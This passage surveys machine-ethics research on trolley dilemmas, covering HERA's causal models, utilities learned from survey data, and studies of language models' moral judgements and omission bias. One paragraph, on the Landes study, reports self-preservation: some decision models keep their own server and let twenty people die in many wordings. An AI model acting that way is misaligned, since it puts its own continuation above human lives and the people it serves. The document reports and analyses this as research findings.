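People who already knew the stories wrote every model of the switch, footbridge and loop cases described so far. Lindner and colleagues call this a limitation of HERA, because someone has to build each causal agency model before the robot can judge anything. They want robots to acquire models themselves, by observing actions or talking with people.

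An agent at a real junction would have to work out at least four things: its options, which might include sounding a horn as well as throwing the switch; variables for what could happen, such as the workman's death and perhaps the collision that kills him; a structural equation for each variable; and utilities for the outcomes. The version of HERA that learns from praise and condemnation works out only the utilities.

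### Models written by experts

Experts can describe the same story differently. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) presents a scenario in which an automatic system managing a railway's tracks can divert a runaway train from five people onto a track where one worker is doing maintenance. The paper sets out the system's argument under four moral theories. Under egoism, the system should do what is best for the railway company, because it acts for the company, and the company would prefer headlines about one death to headlines about five. The Kantian argument has the premise that switching tracks treats the worker as a mere means, and it concludes that the system must let the five die.

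In HERA's model of the switch case, that premise is false because the worker's death is not a means to the rescue. The premise is a judgement made before the Kantian argument is applied, like the label "intentional killing" in Pereira and Saptawijaya's program, so a mistake in it carries over to the verdict.

A model written for one program may also fail in another. Dennis and Fisher give a version of double effect's fifth clause that adds up the utilities of the consequences that are true. Both consequence variables in HERA's switch model stand for deaths, so this version would forbid throwing the switch, as HERA's own clause does when survival is worth 0. To permit it, the modeller would have to replace the second variable with "the five survive", worth +5.

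Experts also have to foresee which facts will matter. Sarmiento and colleagues describe an agent deciding whether to make a vaccine compulsory. At first the conflict is between personal liberty and collective safety. It changes if many people are allergic to the vaccine, and changes again if most of those people belong to one ethnic group. They conclude that describing the problem is as hard as formalising the moral principle, and that this has been easy to miss in thought experiments because they involve few factors and few actions, and their outcomes are known with certainty.

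### Learning from recorded decisions

*Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (Hammond and Belle, 2018) describes a program that learns the probabilities and utilities required by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blameworthiness. The program uses a probabilistic sentential decision diagram, a kind of circuit that computes the probability of any combination of yes-or-no values. Its designers can build in logical rules that give impossible combinations a probability of 0, which speeds up the calculations because the program can ignore those combinations.

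They tested the system on three sets of data, one of which came from a trolley survey. Six kinds of character could be on the main track or the side track: one person, five people, a hundred people, the participant's pet, best friend or family. With a different character on each track, there were 30 line-ups. Participants chose between four options:

- do nothing
- throw a switch that works with probability 0.6
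- push whoever is on the side track in front of the train, which stops it with probability 0.8
- jump in front of the train, which saves everyone else

The survey produced 360 data points, or 12 for each line-up. The model has 12 variables for who is on which track, 4 for the decision and 7 for who lives. The rules allow only 180 of the more than eight million possible combinations of these 23 variables. Each line-up accounts for six of the 180, because the switch and the push can each succeed or fail and the other two options have one result each.

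In all 30 line-ups, the learned model gave the highest probability to the decision that most participants had chosen. This shows that the circuit can represent the survey accurately, even with little data. The match is weak evidence that the model could predict decisions in new situations, because it was tested on the same 30 line-ups that supplied the data.

The program learns utilities by treating the probability of a decision as proportional to its expected utility. If people throw the switch four times as often as they do nothing, throwing it must have four times the expected utility. The program then fits a weight for each character's life to all the decisions. This assumption of proportionality makes unanimous choices hard to interpret. If all 12 participants threw the switch, every other option would have an expected utility of 0, even if the participants thought throwing it was only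 slightly better.

Hammond and Belle found that the learned weights closely matched how often each character survived. They acknowledge that this comparison favours their method, because the program learned the weights from data that included those survival rates. Their second data set, from more than 1,000 people playing a management game, was a harder test because players reported how happy they were with the result. Players' happiness showed no clear positive correlation with how often they used a strategy, so this test does not support the assumption. Hammond and Belle suggest several explanations, such as players not having enough rounds to learn which strategies worked.

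With five people on the main track and one on the side track, throwing the switch gets a blame score of zero for the death of the five when compared with doing nothing, since they would certainly have died if the agent had done nothing. Its overall blame score for their death is 0.307, because the switch fails 40% of the time and the agent could have saved them for certain by sacrificing himself. The score is lower than it would be if saving them did not require that sacrifice. In another example, a hundred people are on the main track and the agent's family may be on the side track. When the probability that the family is there rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the blame for their death if he throws the switch rises from 0.264 to 0.554, and the blame for letting the hundred die falls from 0.153 to 0.110.

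The designers supplied the rest of the model: the options, the variables, and the rules for who lives and dies after each decision. Hammond and Belle assume that the variables stay the same in every model the system considers, and they call this assumption critical.

The model therefore treats the push as a more reliable switch. Under the rules, exactly one of the two groups survives either act, so a failed push spares the person who was pushed. The utilities depend only on who lives. If the people on the main track have a weight of 5 and the person on the side track has a weight of 1, pushing is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 and throwing the switch is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Participants' reluctance to push can affect the decision frequencies the program learns, but the utilities have no term for it. A robot that copied the frequencies might therefore refuse to push where one that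 maximised the learned utility would push.

More data of the same kind would not reveal which deaths are means. Suppose a program records only whether the agent acts and who dies in a thousand runs of the switch case and a thousand of the footbridge case. The switch equation *c*₂ := ¬*a*₁ and the footbridge equation *c*₂ := ¬*c*₁ both fit all the records, because the pattern of deaths is the same in both cases. To tell the equations apart, the program needs a run in which the agent acts and the one person survives, perhaps because the workman jumps clear or the man from the footbridge misses the rails. An engineer could produce such runs in a simulator, but would first have to give it the right physics.

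### Whether language models track causal structure

A large language model skips these steps and produces a verdict directly from a story, without any equations that a person could inspect. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five leading models on the switch case. All five classified pulling the lever as permissible and labelled their reasoning utilitarian.

A language model's answer to such a famous case may come from memory. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examines an experiment by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl whose prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem" and asked whether to pull the lever, without describing the tracks. According to the paper, this wording may trigger a trained default instead of reasoning about the trade-off. The paper compares the original prompt with versions that describe the scene, negate the question or swap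 the order of "Yes" and "No".

A fairer test would keep the topic the same and change only the causal structure. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, did this with 50 scenarios that have nothing to do with trolleys. In one, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which means closing it to residents for a while. Each scenario has eight versions, because the researchers varied three things independently:

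- whether the harm is a means to the good outcome or a side effect
- whether it would happen anyway, for example because the city has ordered construction work
- whether Noor carries out the renovation or fails to stop a colleague from doing so

The researchers gave ten of the scenarios to 100 people and to two 2023 models, GPT-4 and Claude-2. The people and both models judged the act less permissible, and the harm more intended, when the harm was a means to an end or was avoidable. Avoidability affected people's permissibility ratings more, with an estimated difference of 0.24 compared with 0.09 for means. Neither model clearly distinguished acts from omissions. People, if anything, rated acts as slightly more permissible than omissions, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

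The models may not have worked out the causal structure, though. The stories where the harm is a means contain the words "As a means to", so a model could respond to that phrase without following the chain of causes. *CausalFlip* (2026), a benchmark designed to prevent such shortcuts, pairs similarly worded questions whose correct answers are opposite because their causal graphs differ. The same method would suit the switch and footbridge cases.

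The reasons in language models' answers also change with the case. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) sorted models' stated reasons in more than 600 trolley scenarios. Advanced models' reasons were more about duties in balanced scenarios and more about consequences in unbalanced ones. A model's reasons in one case are therefore a poor guide to its principle in the next. This is not necessarily a fault, since a person might do the same.

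One remedy is to put the principle in the prompt. *CORDA* (2026) gives models a ranked list of rules to follow strictly. In one list for the footbridge case, the first rule prohibits direct physical harm to humans and the second requires the model to minimise the number harmed. Pushing a man in front of a trolley plainly breaks the first rule. If a researcher used the same list for the switch case, the model would still have to decide whether diverting a trolley counts as "direct" harm.

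Researchers also have to decide how to treat a refusal to answer, an option a robot at the switch would not have. *CORDA* counts a refusal as choosing the default, which on the footbridge means letting the five die. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* repeats the request and tells the model to choose one of the options. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a small model sometimes wrote that there was no one "right" answer but still reported a confidence of 8.

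### How far wording moves the answers

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares language models with people. The models showed a stronger omission bias, meaning they were more inclined than people to endorse doing nothing. In a second study with 490 participants, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", even when the question was reworded so that "no" stood for a different choice. People did not have this tendency.

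Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, measured omission bias with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and has a friend there who knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether the driver will have him kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether the driver will stop him. Somebody who thinks the deer should die would answer yes and then no, while somebody who thinks it should live would answer no and then yes. Lee and colleagues count two answers of "no" as omission bias and two answers of "yes" as action bias.

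Across 13 models, the rate of omission bias ranged from 6% for GPT-4o to 55% for Gemma-3-12B. In all three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model had the lower rate, such as 11% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one. These rates are higher than they would be for moral dilemmas in general, because the researchers selected questions on which simulated followers of different moral theories disagreed. For the eight models in the main test, the average was 30% on the selected questions and about 17% on a random sample from the full set.

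Answering "no" to both questions in a pair is not always a mistake. In the switch case, the first question would be whether to throw the switch, and the second whether to stop a colleague who is about to throw it. Under the utilitarian principle, the answers are yes and then no. Under HERA's do-no-harm principle, with its separate variable for refraining, both answers are no, because throwing the switch would kill one person and stopping the colleague would kill five. An agent that follows this principle would be biased by Lee and colleagues' measure on every pair of this kind, although it applies one rule consistently. Lee and colleagues say that their measure does not imply that either action or inaction is morally better.

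"No" means inaction in every question, so the test also cannot distinguish a preference for inaction from a habit of saying "no". Cheung and colleagues found such a habit, which could account for some of the bias.

Lee and colleagues then tried four ways of making the eight models reason before answering:

| Instruction | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
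| Think step by step, then answer | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the reversed default, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Reasoning helped when it came before the first answer and worsened the results when it came after a tentative one. Stating a principle first reduced omission bias in six of the eight models but raised it from 49% to 90% in the smaller Llama model. Some of the improvement in other models came from switching to "yes" in both versions, which is just as inconsistent about the outcome.

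In *Jev Meets the Trolley Problem* (2026), published online, the developer Landes put 5,240 trolley set-ups to 14 decision models, a newer kind of system that returns a choice and a probability instead of text. Jev, one of the 14, throws the switch in the standard case, and 11 of the other 13 do so in most wordings. The results varied much more when the side track held the server that the model runs on. With twenty people on the main track, Landes used 24 wordings, each with the consequences listed in two orders. Jev kept its server and let the twenty die in 16 of these 48 versions, Von did so in 47, and GPT-6 Luna and Verdict never did.

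Jev's choices do not fit any fixed value for the server. When Landes put the server on a footbridge with only five people on the track below, Jev pushed it off in 40 of 48 versions. A fixed value would make Jev more willing to sacrifice the server for twenty people than for five. A penalty for using something as a means would not explain these choices either, because it would make Jev less willing to push. Landes notes that the 48 versions are not independent trials, so the counts describe these prompts and are not reliable estimates of how often each model would keep its server.

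In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral views could not be upheld.

### From a story to a formal model

An engineer could use a language model to translate the story into equations and utilities, and a separate program to apply the moral principle. Since the program's only input would be those equations and utilities, two wordings that produced the same ones would get the same verdict.

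Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, divide the work in a similar way to decide what caused an outcome. Their system identifies the events in a story and infers facts about each one, including whether it is a cause on the Halpern-Pearl definition, whether it broke a norm and whether somebody intended it. A fixed algorithm then predicts whether people would call the event a cause. In one story, Janet forgets to oil a machine, Kate from another department notices but does nothing, and the machine breaks down. Oiling the machine is not Kate's job, so on McGrath's view her omission would not be a cause of the breakdown. The algorithm counts her omission as a cause because she knowingly left the machine alone, which matches the answer people gave.

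Zhang and colleagues report that this method brings models' answers closer to people's. They tested it on 1,093 stories, 930 of which GPT-4o wrote by adapting others. For all 930, they confirmed that the algorithm gives the right answer if it starts with the right facts, so a system that uses the algorithm can get these stories wrong only by misreading them. The extracted facts don't include structural equations, so a program could not use them to test whether the five would survive without the victim's death.

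When Fränken and colleagues used GPT-4 to write their scenarios, it did not reliably distinguish means from side effects, so they had it write the two kinds separately, with a person supervising that stage. Newer models may do better, but the format of the translation can also cause errors. *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery* (2026) asks language models for a graph of all the events that lead from a given cause to a given effect. The graph must begin with the cause and end only with the effect. If the cause is throwing the switch and the effect is the survival of the five, the workman's death has no correct place in the graph. A model that left the death out would omit a morally relevant harm, and one that included it would have to draw an arrow from the death to the rescue, which would misrepresent a side effect as a means.

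Other systems translate stories into logic. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), the language model Gemma-4 31B extracts dilemmas from a text and writes the competing duties as constraints for Z3, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together. It is prompted to write duties that exclude each other where possible, such as *X* and not-*X*. If *X* means that the agent acts, the switch and footbridge cases could both take this form. Z3 would confirm that the duties conflict in each case, without any information about whether the person who dies is a means of saving the others. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) uses language models to translate ethical statements into a logic of obligation for Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. A valid proof shows that the conclusion follows from the translated statements, but the translation could be wrong.

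An explicit model would at least give the system reasons an engineer could test. If HERA forbids an act because it uses a death as a means, the engineer can set the death to false and see whether the rescue fails. The reasons in a language model's text do not constrain its answers in this way. Lee and colleagues examined 517 cases in which a model answered "no" to both questions, then answered again after reasoning step by step. The models named a moral theory or principle in 38% of the cases where their answers became consistent, and in 44% of those where they switched to "yes" on both questions.

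Translation would not fully remove the effect of wording, because a language model might write different equations for two versions of the same story. An engineer could compare the two sets of equations and find where they differ, which is easier than explaining why two probabilities differ. But the comparison would not reveal a variable missing from both. In the loop case, for example, both translations might use a single variable for the trolley hitting the man and for his death. Double effect would then forbid turning the trolley in both, and the agreement would look like evidence that the verdict was right.

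The engineer could look for such a gap by asking the language model what would happen if the man survived the collision. But she would have to think of that question herself, because neither translation contains a collision he could survive.
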